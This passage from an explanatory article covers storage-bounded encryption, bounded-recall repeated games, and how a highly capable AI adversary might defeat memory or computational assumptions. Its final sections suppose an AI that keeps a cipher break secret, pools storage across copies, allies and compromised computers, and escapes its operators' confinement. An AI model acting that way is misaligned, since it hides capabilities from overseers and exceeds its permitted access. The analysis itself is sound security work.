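People with such secrets have a simpler option, which Juang compares with hyper-encryption. They can meet and exchange a portable disk full of random bits. At September 2026 prices, two 8 TB disks cost about $800 and hold a one-time pad that lasts 22 years at a gigabyte a day. Cheap disks have thus made the one-time pad much more practical, while weakening the bounded storage model. The pad needs no satellite and no assumption about Eve's memory. But Alice needs a separate pad for each correspondent, whereas hyper-encryption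 needs only a couple of kilobytes of key for each. Anyone who copies the disk can also read everything she sends with the rest of the pad.

Schneier also suggested that Eve could store the broadcast without disks by putting up another satellite and keeping the bits travelling round in a transmission loop. A loop holds as many bits as enter it during one trip round, so sending faster increases its capacity and does not defeat it. Ben (2002), in a mailing-list post headed *Unbreakable?*, similarly said that a long enough delay line would defeat a related scheme.

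To hold a whole day's broadcast, a single loop must take a day to go round, which at the speed of light means a length of about 26 billion kilometres. If each trip takes a quarter of a second instead, Eve needs about 350,000 loops in parallel. Schneier conceded that satellite storage was science fiction, but no more so than the original idea. His attack does not contradict the proofs, because they count bits in a loop towards m like any others, but it shows that counting Eve's disks may miss some of her storage.

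### Why the broadcast has to be truly random

The broadcaster also has to generate the random bits. Cachin and Maurer warned that this may cost more than sending them, although many users can share the expense. Sending the 420-petabyte broadcast over a day requires 39 trillion new random bits every second.

Physical sources of randomness include electronic noise, radioactive decay and the noise in a camera chip. Their output is usually biased. John von Neumann's classic method for removing bias takes coin tosses in pairs, outputs one value for heads-tails and the other for tails-heads, and discards the rest. This is slow, using four tosses on average for every bit of output even with a fair coin. The broadcaster can skip this step because the proofs only require X to have enough min-entropy, and Alice and Bob's extractor removes the bias from the few bits they use.

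Anderson and colleagues suggest using a natural source, such as the radio telescope LOFAR, which they say can transmit several tens of terabits per second. Nobody then has to generate the random data, but Alice and Bob need a reliable estimate of how unpredictable the signal is.

Generating the broadcast with a pseudorandom generator would be much cheaper, but Eve, with unlimited computing power, could then search for the seed, as in the one-round key agreement based on one-way functions. If a 256-bit seed produces an exabyte, she needs to store only the first 356 bits, or 45 bytes, because the chance that at least one wrong seed would produce the same bits is about 2^−100.

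There are only 2^256 possible broadcasts, so X has at most 256 bits of min-entropy however long it is. Eve needs to store only 256 bits to remove all of it, and no extractor can then produce a key from X that is secret from her.

Adding fresh randomness from time to time increases the storage Eve needs only in proportion to the amount added. Suppose the broadcaster uses a new 256-bit seed for every 32 KB of output. Eve can work out each seed as the data arrives and store it instead of the output. An exabyte of broadcast then fits into about a petabyte, and her disks cost $17,000 instead of $17 million.

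Nobody can try 2^256 seeds today, so a pseudorandom broadcast would be secure against a real eavesdropper until someone breaks the generator, but it would not give everlasting security. Listeners also can't check whether the broadcast is truly random, because the output of a good generator passes every test they could feasibly run. They have to trust the broadcaster to use real randomness and not to keep a copy.

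### Staying in step

Alice and Bob must also agree on the position of each bit. At 100 Gbit/s, each bit lasts ten picoseconds. Anderson and colleagues regarded this as one of the most serious obstacles, because an error of one position ruins decryption in most schemes and could waste days of work. The best atomic clocks of the time were accurate to about two parts in 10^14, but were bulky and expensive. Over the day and a half of Dziembowski and Maurer's example, even these clocks could drift by about 250 bit positions.

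Anderson and colleagues found that Maurer's cipher, in the version that Dziembowski and Maurer proved secure, tolerates this better than most. In the small grid used earlier to explain the cipher, Alice reads the blocks 1010, 0101 and 0011 and gets the pad 1100. If Bob is one position late in every row, he reads 0100, 1011 and 0111 and gets 1000. The first three bits of his pad are the last three bits of Alice's. Because his pad is shifted by one place but not scrambled, Alice can encode her message in a way that lets him work out the shift.

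They also calculated how many bits of the pad Alice has to give up. If Bob may be off by up to 250 positions in either direction, with every shift equally likely, specifying the shift takes 9 bits and he loses 125 bits of the pad on average, so Alice gives up at most about 134 bits of a 10-gigabit pad. The result shows that suitable codes exist but does not construct them, and explicit codes were still in development in 2005.

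The calculation assumes that Bob's clock is off by the same amount throughout. The rows of the grid go out one after another, so if his clock drifts between them, his blocks no longer line up and the XOR is useless. A broadcaster can reduce this problem by numbering sections of the stream, but a natural source has no such labels.

Even a receiver with perfect timing misreads some bits, and the protocols tolerate only a limited number of errors. The broadcaster can add redundant bits so that receivers can correct errors, but this lengthens the transmission without making Eve store more, because she can recalculate the redundant bits from the others.

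### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have put a storage-bounded cipher into regular use. When the Harvard Gazette asked Rabin in 2001 whether he had tried his scheme on a real satellite, he replied that a mathematical proof made a trial unnecessary, and that work on an implementation had begun. Four years later, Anderson and colleagues still listed several engineering problems to solve first.

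The company TriStrata used a cipher that looked similar. A former engineer there, posting as alex at alten.org (2006), recalled that it typically XORed four 64 KB strips, each from a 250 KB string of random bits. The strings total about a megabyte, which any attacker can store, so the proofs in the bounded storage model do not cover the cipher. An attack became feasible after about 32 KB of message. The cipher was attractive because XOR is much faster than an ordinary cipher, but the engineer remembered that generating random bits was very slow and managing the pads was "really hairy".

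Rabin later moved to a different assumption, which he called the limited access model. Thousands of servers offer pages of random bits. Each server hands out a page at most twice, then destroys it and creates a new one. Alice and Bob use a short shared key to choose the same pages and combine them into a one-time pad. An adversary who requests and stores every page gains nothing, because each page she receives can go to at most one other person, so Alice and Bob never both have it.

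Here Eve's storage can be unlimited, but she can watch or break into only a limited number of servers, for example no more than half. Juang wrote a working version in Java, with an email program for the users, and tested it on a small network.

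## Players with limited memory in repeated games

Game theory also studies players who, like Eve, have limited memory. In a repeated game, the same players meet in every round, and everyone sees every move. A player who can recall only part of the past may still miss a pattern that the others have created. This research began in the early 1980s, before Maurer's cipher, and requires no encryption or broadcast. As in the bounded storage model, the players can usually compute without limit.

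### What a forgetful player knows

In the standard theory of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's information. Eve's information is whatever is in her memory. Suppose X has three bits and she has stored only the XOR of the first two, which is 1. X could then be 010, 011, 100 or 101, so she knows that the first two bits differ but doesn't know the third. With unlimited computing power she can check any statement against all four strings, so she knows every consequence of what she stored.

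By contrast, someone with perfect memory but limited computing power may see the product of two large primes and be unable to find the factors, even though only one pair of primes has that product. By the standard definition of knowledge she knows the factors, so the definition describes her badly.

The theory also has to change because Eve lacks perfect recall. Game theorists often assume that players have it, meaning that they never lose knowledge they once had, but Eve knew the third bit while it was passing and no longer does. Without perfect recall, it matters when a player makes random choices. A player with perfect recall can draw a complete plan at random before the game or toss coins along the way, and the results are equivalent. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the two methods are not equivalent for machines with limited memory. No random choice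 among deterministic finite machines can reproduce the behavior of a single-state machine that tosses a coin in every round, because each deterministic machine eventually repeats itself.

In most of the results below, players choose a complete plan at random before the first round and use no randomness afterwards. The plan doesn't count towards their memory, so they can use it as a very long secret key.

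### Recall and automata

A player with bounded recall chooses each move by looking only at the last n rounds. The other common model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state together with the other players' moves determines its next state. A machine with a million states can store about 20 bits.

An automaton can carry out any bounded-recall strategy if it has one state for every possible record of the recalled rounds. With two players and two moves each, ten rounds have 4^10 possible records, or about a million. But a player with bounded recall can't carry out every automaton's strategy. A machine with 101 states can make one move 100 times, make a different move once, and start again. A player who recalls ten rounds can't do this, because round 101 can look the same as round 90.

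Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a longer memory gives a player little advantage in long two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player recalls the last n rounds and the other recalls the last m, with m larger than n, the first player can do about as well per round as in a game played once, provided the logarithm of m is small compared with n.

In Neyman's version of the proof, the players play matching pennies, where one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The weaker player recalls the last n moves and his opponent recalls the last m. He tosses a coin m² times in advance and repeats that sequence for ever. If m is 10,000, the sequence has 100 million tosses, and if n is 100, the chance that some run of 100 tosses occurs twice is about one in 250 trillion. He can therefore work out exactly where he is in the sequence from his last 100 moves.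 His opponent recalls only a ten-thousandth of the sequence, so she can't tell what comes next. If her recall is exponentially longer than his, she can learn the sequence and win almost every round. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for what each player can expect in a long game, depending on its length and both players' recall.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes the computational counterpart. One player generates moves with a pseudorandom generator, and an opponent who can run for only a limited number of steps guesses each move correctly with probability barely above one half. If trying to guess slightly lowers the opponent's payoff, guessing is not worthwhile. As with a pseudorandom broadcast, an opponent with unlimited computing power could search for the seed, even with little memory.

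Unlimited computing power also helps a player find the best reply to an opponent with limited memory. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) discusses how hard that calculation can be in games whose conditions change from round to round.

### Cooperation in a game with a known end

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), they defect throughout.

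Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that players with limited memory can cooperate in equilibrium. For any whole number j, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players use automata with between T^(1/j) and T^j states, there is an equilibrium in which their average payoffs are within 1/j of what they would get by always cooperating. With j = 10 and ten billion rounds, assuming that is long enough, the result covers automata with 10 to 10^100 states. Even the largest of these has only about 332 bits of memory, while a full record of the game takes 20 billion bits.

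An automaton that cooperates until the last round and then defects needs T states to count the T rounds. A smaller automaton can't do this against a partner who always cooperates. The theorem also covers automata large enough to count, and against them plain cooperation would not be stable. The equilibrium play must then be complicated enough that a player who follows it has no states left for counting.

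*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and shows that restricting one of the two players can be enough. The effect disappears once every automaton has at least e^(cT) states, where c is a constant that depends on the game. Neyman shows that the equilibria are then those of the ordinary game, because the players can record everything that has happened. The limit matters only while the record is longer than the memory, as with the broadcast X.

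In a game with no fixed end, players can sustain cooperation without a memory limit, and a limit need not prevent it. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) proves that the folk theorem, the classic result about which outcomes repeated play can support, still holds for strategies with bounded recall.

### Coordinating in front of Eve

In a three-player game, two players can use the third's limited memory to coordinate against her. Bavly and Peretz (2019) illustrate this in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* with a three-player version of matching pennies. Alice, Bob and Eve each show heads or tails, and Eve loses a point if all three coins match and nothing otherwise.

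If Alice and Bob toss their coins independently, both show heads a quarter of the time and both show tails a quarter of the time, so Eve loses a quarter of a point per round on average, whichever side she picks. If they could secretly toss one coin between them, their coins would always match and she would lose half a point. Players with full memory can't do this, because everything that might link Alice's next move to Bob's is in the public history, which Eve has also seen. She can therefore guarantee herself an average of −1/4 per round.

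Now suppose Alice and Bob each recall 1,000 rounds and Eve recalls ten. Alice tosses a coin 1,000 times before the game, plays the results in order, and then repeats the sequence forever. Bob plays anything for the first 1,000 rounds, then copies what Alice played 1,000 rounds earlier. Their coins then match in every round, without any private communication.

The ten rounds Eve recalls contain ten matched moves by the pair and ten moves of her own, which together give her at most 20 bits of information about the sequence. By a lemma of Neyman and Okada, which Bavly and Peretz also use, she therefore has on average at most 20/1,000 = 0.02 bits about each toss. With that little information, she can guess a fair coin toss correctly at most about 58 per cent of the time. She therefore loses at least 42 per cent of rounds, and her guaranteed payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.42 or lower.

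The scheme fails if Eve recalls 600 rounds, still less than the 1,000-round cycle, because she can use her own moves as extra storage. In odd rounds she copies the side the pair showed 501 rounds earlier. In even rounds she looks at the copy she made 499 rounds earlier, which matches what the pair showed 1,000 rounds earlier and will therefore show now, and she plays the other side. She loses half of the odd rounds and none of the even ones, which brings her average back to −1/4. She also needs an occasional marker to keep track of odd and even rounds, but this has little effect on her average.

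### Peretz's construction

Ron Peretz's *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two players who each recall n rounds to deceive an observer who recalls m rounds. The players choose their strategies independently. They succeed if, in nearly every round, their next pair of moves looks to the observer like a fresh draw from a fixed joint distribution, such as two coins that always match. The condition depends on n, m and the distribution.

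According to Bavly and Peretz, Alice and Bob can play a repeating cycle of about 2n matched random moves in matching pennies, although each recalls only n rounds. An observer who sees only their coins and recalls more rounds than either of them, but fewer than 2n, still can't predict the next move.

Because Eve can also store information in her own moves, this does not settle how much she loses. Peretz proved a stronger result for a modified game in which Alice has many duplicates of one of her moves. The duplicates have the same payoffs but look different, so Alice can convey more information in each round. With enough duplicates, she and Bob can keep Eve's payoff close to −1/2 even if Eve recalls any fixed multiple of the number of rounds they do, such as ten times as many.

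### Help from a stronger player

Bavly and Neyman, in *Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality* (2014), study games in which the players' memories differ more widely. They show that strong players can coordinate the moves of weak ones through public play and conceal this from an opponent of intermediate strength. The result holds for both bounded recall and automata. An earlier version, *Online Concealed Correlation by Boundedly Rational Players* (Neyman and Bavly, 2003), measures the concealment by the payoff that the intermediate player can still guarantee herself.

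A simple scheme shows how this is possible. A fourth player, Carol, has four moves and a very long recall, while Alice and Bob recall only 20 rounds. Alice and Bob each draw a random table that assigns heads or tails to every possible run of Carol's last 20 moves, about a trillion entries. Carol first runs through all the possibilities and learns both tables. After that, she tries to pick each move so that the two tables agree on what comes next. Each of her four moves makes the tables agree with probability one half, so at least one does with probability 15/16.

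Suppose Eve recalls a million rounds, far more than Alice and Bob. She sees every move Carol makes but has forgotten almost everything she saw of the tables. As long as Carol avoids runs that Eve can still recall, Eve cannot predict the next toss, and she loses about 47 per cent of the time.

Bavly and Neyman also characterise the equilibrium payoffs in a class of games where a designer sends public signals to the players. These signals can help some players coordinate against another, even though every player receives them.

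### How much recall Eve needs

Bavly and Peretz proved that without a stronger player's help, the average correlation between Alice's and Bob's moves, given what Eve recalls, is at most proportional to n/m.

Alice and Bob draw their plans independently, so only the rounds they both recall can link their future moves. Each round has eight possible outcomes, or three bits, so n rounds contain at most 3n bits. Bavly and Peretz show that the two players' plans for the rounds ahead can share at most twice that, or 6n bits. Over a block of m rounds, this averages at most 6n/m bits per round. If Eve recalls 1,000 times as many rounds as they do, the average is at most 0.006 bits, and by their formula her guaranteed payoff can fall by at most about 0.09, apart from an error that vanishes as all the recalls grow.

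Eve also has to exploit her better memory without giving Alice and Bob new information they could use to coordinate. In Bavly and Peretz's strategy, she prepares a plan for a block of nearly m rounds that does well whatever Alice and Bob remember when the block starts. She draws many such plans independently and goes through them in a fixed cycle. The cycle is too long for Alice and Bob to learn much about it.

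The table gives Eve's guaranteed payoff in a long game of three-player matching pennies. Alice and Bob recall n rounds each, and Eve recalls m.

| Eve's recall | Eve's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|
| Any fixed multiple of n | Can be close to −1/2 if Alice has enough duplicate moves |
| Grows faster than n, but slower than exponentially | About −1/4 |
| Exponentially larger than n | About 0 |

Key agreement in the bounded storage model with one broadcast works until m is about n², but secrecy between players with bounded recall fails once m is much larger than n. The difference is probably due to what each model lets players remember. Alice and Bob can store bits from secret positions throughout a broadcast, but players with bounded recall all remember the most recent rounds, so Eve, who remembers more rounds, has everything they have.

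Automata can choose what to remember, but Bavly and Peretz prove a similar limit for them, with the logarithm of the number of states in place of the number of rounds. In *The complexity of interacting automata* (2016), Gossner, Hernández and Peretz found that a pair of automata with n states each behaves in some respects like a single automaton with about n log n states.

### Doing without a mediator

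Alice and Bob sometimes want to coordinate without knowing each other's moves in advance. Suppose they are driving towards the same crossing. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. A mediator randomly picks one of the three outcomes that avoid a crash and privately tells each driver what to do. If Alice is told to yield, Bob is equally likely to have either instruction, so yielding gives her 4 on average and going gives her 3.5. Both drivers do best by obeying, and each gets 5 on average. The instructions are private because if Alice knew that Bob would yield too, she would go and get 7.

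Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium and have looked for ways to replace the mediator with conversation before the game. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) summarises several such results. One, by Ben-Porath, requires at least three players, each of whom must get more from the correlated equilibrium than from their worst equilibrium without a mediator. Chen (2023), in *Correlation with Forwarding*, lets three players send each other private messages that they can authenticate and pass on. For two players, who have no third person to rely on, Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin designed a cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator, but it depends on a computational assumption.

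Oblivious transfer in the bounded storage model could replace that assumption, although this is an inference from Kilian's theorem and not a published result about games. Since oblivious transfer is enough for any joint computation, Alice and Bob could compute the mediator's random draw together, and each would learn only their own instruction, even with unlimited computing power. They would have to finish all the long transmissions before either of them moves, and the limit on the receiver's memory would have to hold until the last transfer. One of them will learn their instruction first and could then break off the conversation, so the other needs a credible punishment. In the driving example, if Alice breaks off, Bob can respond by going, which leaves her with at most 2, less than she expects from obeying either instruction. If they play repeatedly and want new instructions each round,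 they need new transfers each round, and the memory limit has to hold until the final set. The protocol has a small chance of failing, so obeying would be very nearly the best choice.

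## Memory or computation as the limit on a highly capable AI

Unlike the players in these games, Alice and Bob have to guess how much their adversary can remember. That adversary may one day be an AI system that is better at mathematics than any human cryptographer and controls far more hardware than they do, acting as an eavesdropper or as the other party in a joint computation. They would have to assume some limit on it, for example that it can't solve a particular mathematical problem or can't store everything they send.

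A highly capable AI might have the mathematical skill to break a cipher that rests on an unproven assumption, but that skill can't recover bits that nobody stored. The bounded storage assumption fails if the AI has enough disks to record the whole transmission, though extra hardware makes little difference against a good cipher.

### Why better mathematics doesn't help against a memory limit

The limit on what m stored bits can reveal about X holds for every function Eve could apply to X, so it would still apply if an AI discovered a far cleverer way to summarise X than anyone has thought of. Raz's theorem about learning parities also covers methods not yet discovered.

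A proof can contain a mistake, as the 2004 proof of the quadratic limit did. But better mathematicians can't refute a correct proof, and computers can do much of the checking. A cryptographer on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof still depends on how people formulated the theorem, and that judging the formulation often takes an expert. For a storage-bounded cipher, an important question about the formulation is whether the memory bound m covers everything the AI could store.

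A computational assumption also has to hold for much longer than a storage assumption, because Eve can record ciphertexts and decrypt them if somebody later breaks the problem protecting them. Cloudflare calls this a "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack. If a secret must last 30 years, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody breaks the problem, the chance that the secret survives is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. If the secret depends on a storage limit instead, the estimate of Eve's storage has to be right only until the broadcast ends.

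A wrong assumption about the AI's computing power can also do wider damage than a wrong assumption about its memory. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language models can break ciphers, notes that one successful attack on an algorithm defeats every system built on it and may expose past traffic too. If Alice and Bob underestimate the AI's storage, they expose only the messages that relied on broadcasts it recorded, although other people who used the same broadcasts may have theirs exposed as well.

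An AI that finds a fast algorithm for breaking a cipher can keep it secret, and its victims would go on using the cipher because they couldn't tell it was broken. Storage is harder to hide, since an exabyte of disks takes up space, uses power and costs money. These requirements don't guarantee that anyone will notice the disks, but they give Alice and Bob a basis for estimating how much memory an adversary has.

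### What more hardware buys

More hardware helps an AI little against a cipher if the best attack is to try every key, but it helps much more against a broadcast that is secure only because the AI cannot store enough of it. Suppose the AI's computing power and storage both grow tenfold every year for ten years. Alice can offset the growth in computing power by making her key 34 bits longer, but offsetting the growth in storage would require a broadcast 10 billion times longer.

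The world's storage grows much more slowly than that. Seagate's shipments rose by 34 per cent in a year, and at that rate they would be about 19 times as large in ten years. But an AI can also take a larger share of existing disks. It can buy them, rent them or pool them with allies, and the amount it gets rises in proportion to what it can spend. At the cloud prices quoted earlier, an exabyte costs about $7 million a month.

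How long the AI has to store the broadcast X depends on the protocol. In Cachin and Maurer's key agreement, Alice and Bob announce their positions soon after the broadcast, so the AI can look up those bits and delete the rest. If Alice and Bob already share a short key, the AI has to keep all of X until it steals the key or works it out. Working out the key may be difficult, but the security proofs don't guarantee this once the AI has stored all of X.

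The strongest argument for a computational assumption is therefore the exponential margin, but this margin lasts only until someone finds an attack whose running time grows more slowly. For most ciphers, nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible, so it matters how good AI systems have become at looking for one.

### Assumptions that AI has already weakened

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed against HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and its security depends on how hard it is to work out how one lattice can be rotated to match another.

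Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not shown whether finding one was feasible. The model found one. This cut the expected work of attacking HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Hardware that improved tenfold every year would take nearly eight years to give an attacker the same gain. The model used about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher.

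For the larger versions of HAWK, The Hacker News (2026) gives the following estimates of the number of basic operations an attack would take:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so both versions remain impractical to attack. The attack is still exponential, and HAWK's designers could have restored the scheme's strength by doubling the key size. But they had designed HAWK to be efficient, and larger keys would have removed most of its appeal. According to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, although they had known about the attack since June.

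Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness. *Cryptography Engineering* describes the attack as a thorough application of well-known tools, and calls this more worrying than new mathematics would have been. Any scheme that experts have studied little may have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic's other July result concerned AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its security margin. The model made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, equivalent to shortening the key by eight to ten bits. The attacker would still have to get someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, about 650 billion zettabytes of data, under a single key.

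### The lattice results of November 2026

A result published on 30 November 2026 is more directly relevant to encryption that people use. NIST had standardised two lattice-based schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on a problem similar to the one behind the parity cipher, except that each equation contains a small error. Their equations also have an algebraic structure, which makes the keys much shorter.

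Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that, for very large keys, solves some of these structured problems faster than any earlier method. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method is still much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. The company also says that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that three other papers it released that day raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

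According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial under a certain way of scaling up the problem. Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than polynomial growth but much slower than exponential growth. For a simplified example, suppose an attack on a problem of size 1,024 takes 2^100 steps. Doubling the size raises the number of steps to 2^200 if it grows exponentially, but only to 2^121 if it grows like n^(log₂ n).

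Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers. The panel found that if the quantum-resistant encryption standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. This affects the main argument for computational assumptions, because longer keys would add less protection. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and doesn't yet know whether that could ever threaten the standards themselves.

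Root.cz reports the panel's preliminary view that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as a number of qubits rather than operations. Either way, no machine could run the attack.

In July 2026, a different model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, found the main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), which the paper's author checked and simplified. The algorithm solves a quantum problem closely connected to equations with errors, but it needs a quasi-polynomial number of special quantum states as input. Known methods of turning a lattice problem into such states produce only a polynomial number of clean ones, so the result does not break lattice encryption. Breaking it this way would require a version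 of the algorithm that needs fewer states or a way to produce more clean ones.

AI has also helped to improve known attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimisation made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. Cryptographers already expected a large quantum computer to break RSA, one of the older public-key systems.

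None of these results breaks a deployed system. But in public-key cryptography, AI has substantially weakened the assumption behind one serious candidate for standardisation and reduced confidence in the long-term growth of security for two standards.

### Not all computational assumptions are equally exposed

Public-key cryptography needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret that makes reversing it easy. *Cryptography Engineering* points out that people have found only a handful of mathematical structures with these properties, and that too few experts have studied them to be sure no better attacks exist. The structure that makes such a scheme useful may also help an attacker, as a symmetry in HAWK did.

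The designers of ciphers such as AES don't need to build in a secret shortcut for reversing the calculation, because Alice and Bob use the same key, so they can make the calculation as messy as they like. AI has so far made only modest progress against these ciphers, although that may change if models develop entirely new methods of attack.

Someone might show that no public-key scheme can be secure while ordinary ciphers remain strong. Cryptographers call this hypothetical world Minicrypt. The one-round protocol that combines a memory limit with a one-way function would still work there, so two strangers could agree on a key by sending more data than an eavesdropper can store. A memory limit would matter much more than it does today, because ordinary key agreement would be impossible. If one-way functions didn't exist either, the strangers would have to use the unconditional protocols.

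People also need time to learn how much an AI has achieved. Anthropic's model found its AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. An attack that runs on a small version of its target, like the one on HAWK, is much easier to check. Engineers can't test attacks that need a quantum computer nobody has built. Alice and Bob may therefore hear of a weakness months after a model has found it, even if the model's developers tell everyone as soon as they are sure.

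### Which memory counts

In the traditional variant, m has to cover everything the AI has stored about the broadcast by the time the broadcast ends. This includes data on its own disks, those of its copies and allies, rented machines, and any computers it has broken into. Data moving around a long transmission loop also counts, as do the AI's parameters if it can adjust them during the broadcast.

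Copies of an AI are well suited to recording a broadcast together. If 100,000 machines have 10 TB each, they can store an exabyte between them. The copies can agree beforehand which stretch of the stream each machine will record, so the machines need not exchange any data during the broadcast. When the copies later learn which positions Alice and Bob used, each machine only has to send back the few bits from its own stretch, so slow connections between the machines would not protect Alice and Bob.

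A language model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, does not provide the memory limit that bounded-storage security needs. A model that can write files can save far more than its context window holds and read back whatever it needs. In Anthropic's AES project, the agents produced about a billion tokens (words or parts of words), which take up only a few gigabytes. The agent that found the central idea began by reviewing what earlier agents had discovered, and then wrote a report for later ones.

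A context window could serve as the memory limit only if the AI could not store data anywhere else. Its operators would have to cut it off from files, networks and other agents until the transmission ended, and Alice and Bob would have to trust them to do so. Alice and Bob normally can't check that the AI is cut off when the eavesdropper is an outsider.

The AI can't prove to Alice and Bob that its memory is limited either. A proof of space, like those described for smart cards, shows that a machine has used at least a certain amount of memory, but it can't show that the machine has no more, because the machine can leave spare disks out of the test. Alice and Bob therefore have to estimate how much memory the AI could obtain with its money and contacts, and add a margin for what they don't know about.

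In protocols with several long rounds, an AI that notices the protocol has started can rent more storage before the last round ends.

### A limit on working memory is different

Some streaming protocols assume a limit on all the memory Eve uses while they run, including her working memory. Alice and Bob may not be able to estimate how much memory an AI would use from the calculations it has to perform, because a calculation that normally uses a lot of memory may have a slower version that needs very little.

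Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any calculation that takes a multitape Turing machine t steps can be simulated using memory of order √(t log t). A multitape Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the simulation needs about 6 million bits, or less than a megabyte. The best earlier simulation needed memory of order t/log t, or about 25 billion bits.

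The simulation divides the calculation into blocks of b steps. Computing the result of one block requires the results of only a few earlier blocks, which in turn depend on others. This produces a tree with up to about t/b levels, in which each result takes about b bits. The obvious method keeps one result in memory for every level, or about t bits in total. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees with memory for only a few results, plus about log b bits for each level. The total is around b + (t/b) × log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

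The method saves memory by recalculating the same blocks many times. This takes longer, but the extra time doesn't hinder an adversary with unlimited computing power. So far, the theorem covers random-access machines, which can jump to any place in memory and resemble real computers more closely, only when their pattern of jumps is predictable.

Williams's theorem reduces the memory needed to calculate something from data that is still available, so it does not help the AI recover a broadcast in the bounded storage model. When the simulation recalculates a block, it may have to read part of the original input again, but the broadcast X is gone by then. The theorem does not affect Raz's bound for a similar reason, since each equation is sent only once.

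Proving that a calculation needs a lot of memory is difficult, especially if its answer is short. In *On the Need for (Quantum) Memory with Short Outputs*, Hao, Huang and Liu (2026) found the first problem with a short answer for which the fastest solution requires a very large memory. In this problem, an algorithm can look up values of two random functions, H and G, and has to find two different pairs of inputs. The two values of H in each pair must add up to zero modulo N, and G must give the same output for both pairs.

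An algorithm with plenty of memory needs about N lookups, while one with hardly any memory needs at least about N^(5/4). If N is 2^80, the algorithm with hardly any memory needs at least about 2^100 lookups, or about a million times as many.

The proof treats each lookup of G on a pair as adding that pair to a list. An algorithm that solves the problem must have looked up a great many pairs whose H values add up to zero, so the list ends up containing many such pairs. Researchers already knew how to prove memory bounds for tasks that involve producing a long list, and Hao and colleagues extended those methods to these pairs.

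Having little memory increases the number of lookups only by a factor that is a power of N. This factor shrinks as memory grows, and the bound no longer shows any increase once memory reaches about N^(1/3), which is around 100 million bits when N is 2^80. The difference is smaller still in the quantum example, a version with groups of four inputs. With N = 2^240, a quantum computer with plenty of memory needs about 2^80 lookups, and one with hardly any needs at least about 2^84.

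A shortage of working memory may only slow an AI down, and a faster machine can make up for the lost time. A protocol that relies on low memory to slow the AI down therefore still depends on a limit on its computing speed. But if the AI failed to store enough of the random string X, no amount of extra time will help.

### Using both limits together

Alice and Bob can rely on both assumptions by encrypting a message with an ordinary cipher and then encrypting the result with a pad from a broadcast, using two independent keys. To read the message, the AI must break the cipher and must also have stored enough of the broadcast when it went out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and the security of the broadcast pad doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem.

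The keys have to be independent for this to work. If Alice and Bob take the short key for the broadcast from a public key agreement, they run into the problem of the hybrid model. Double encryption also takes as many resources as the broadcast, so it makes sense mainly for people who need secrecy for decades and can't exchange a disk of random bits.

### What neither assumption covers

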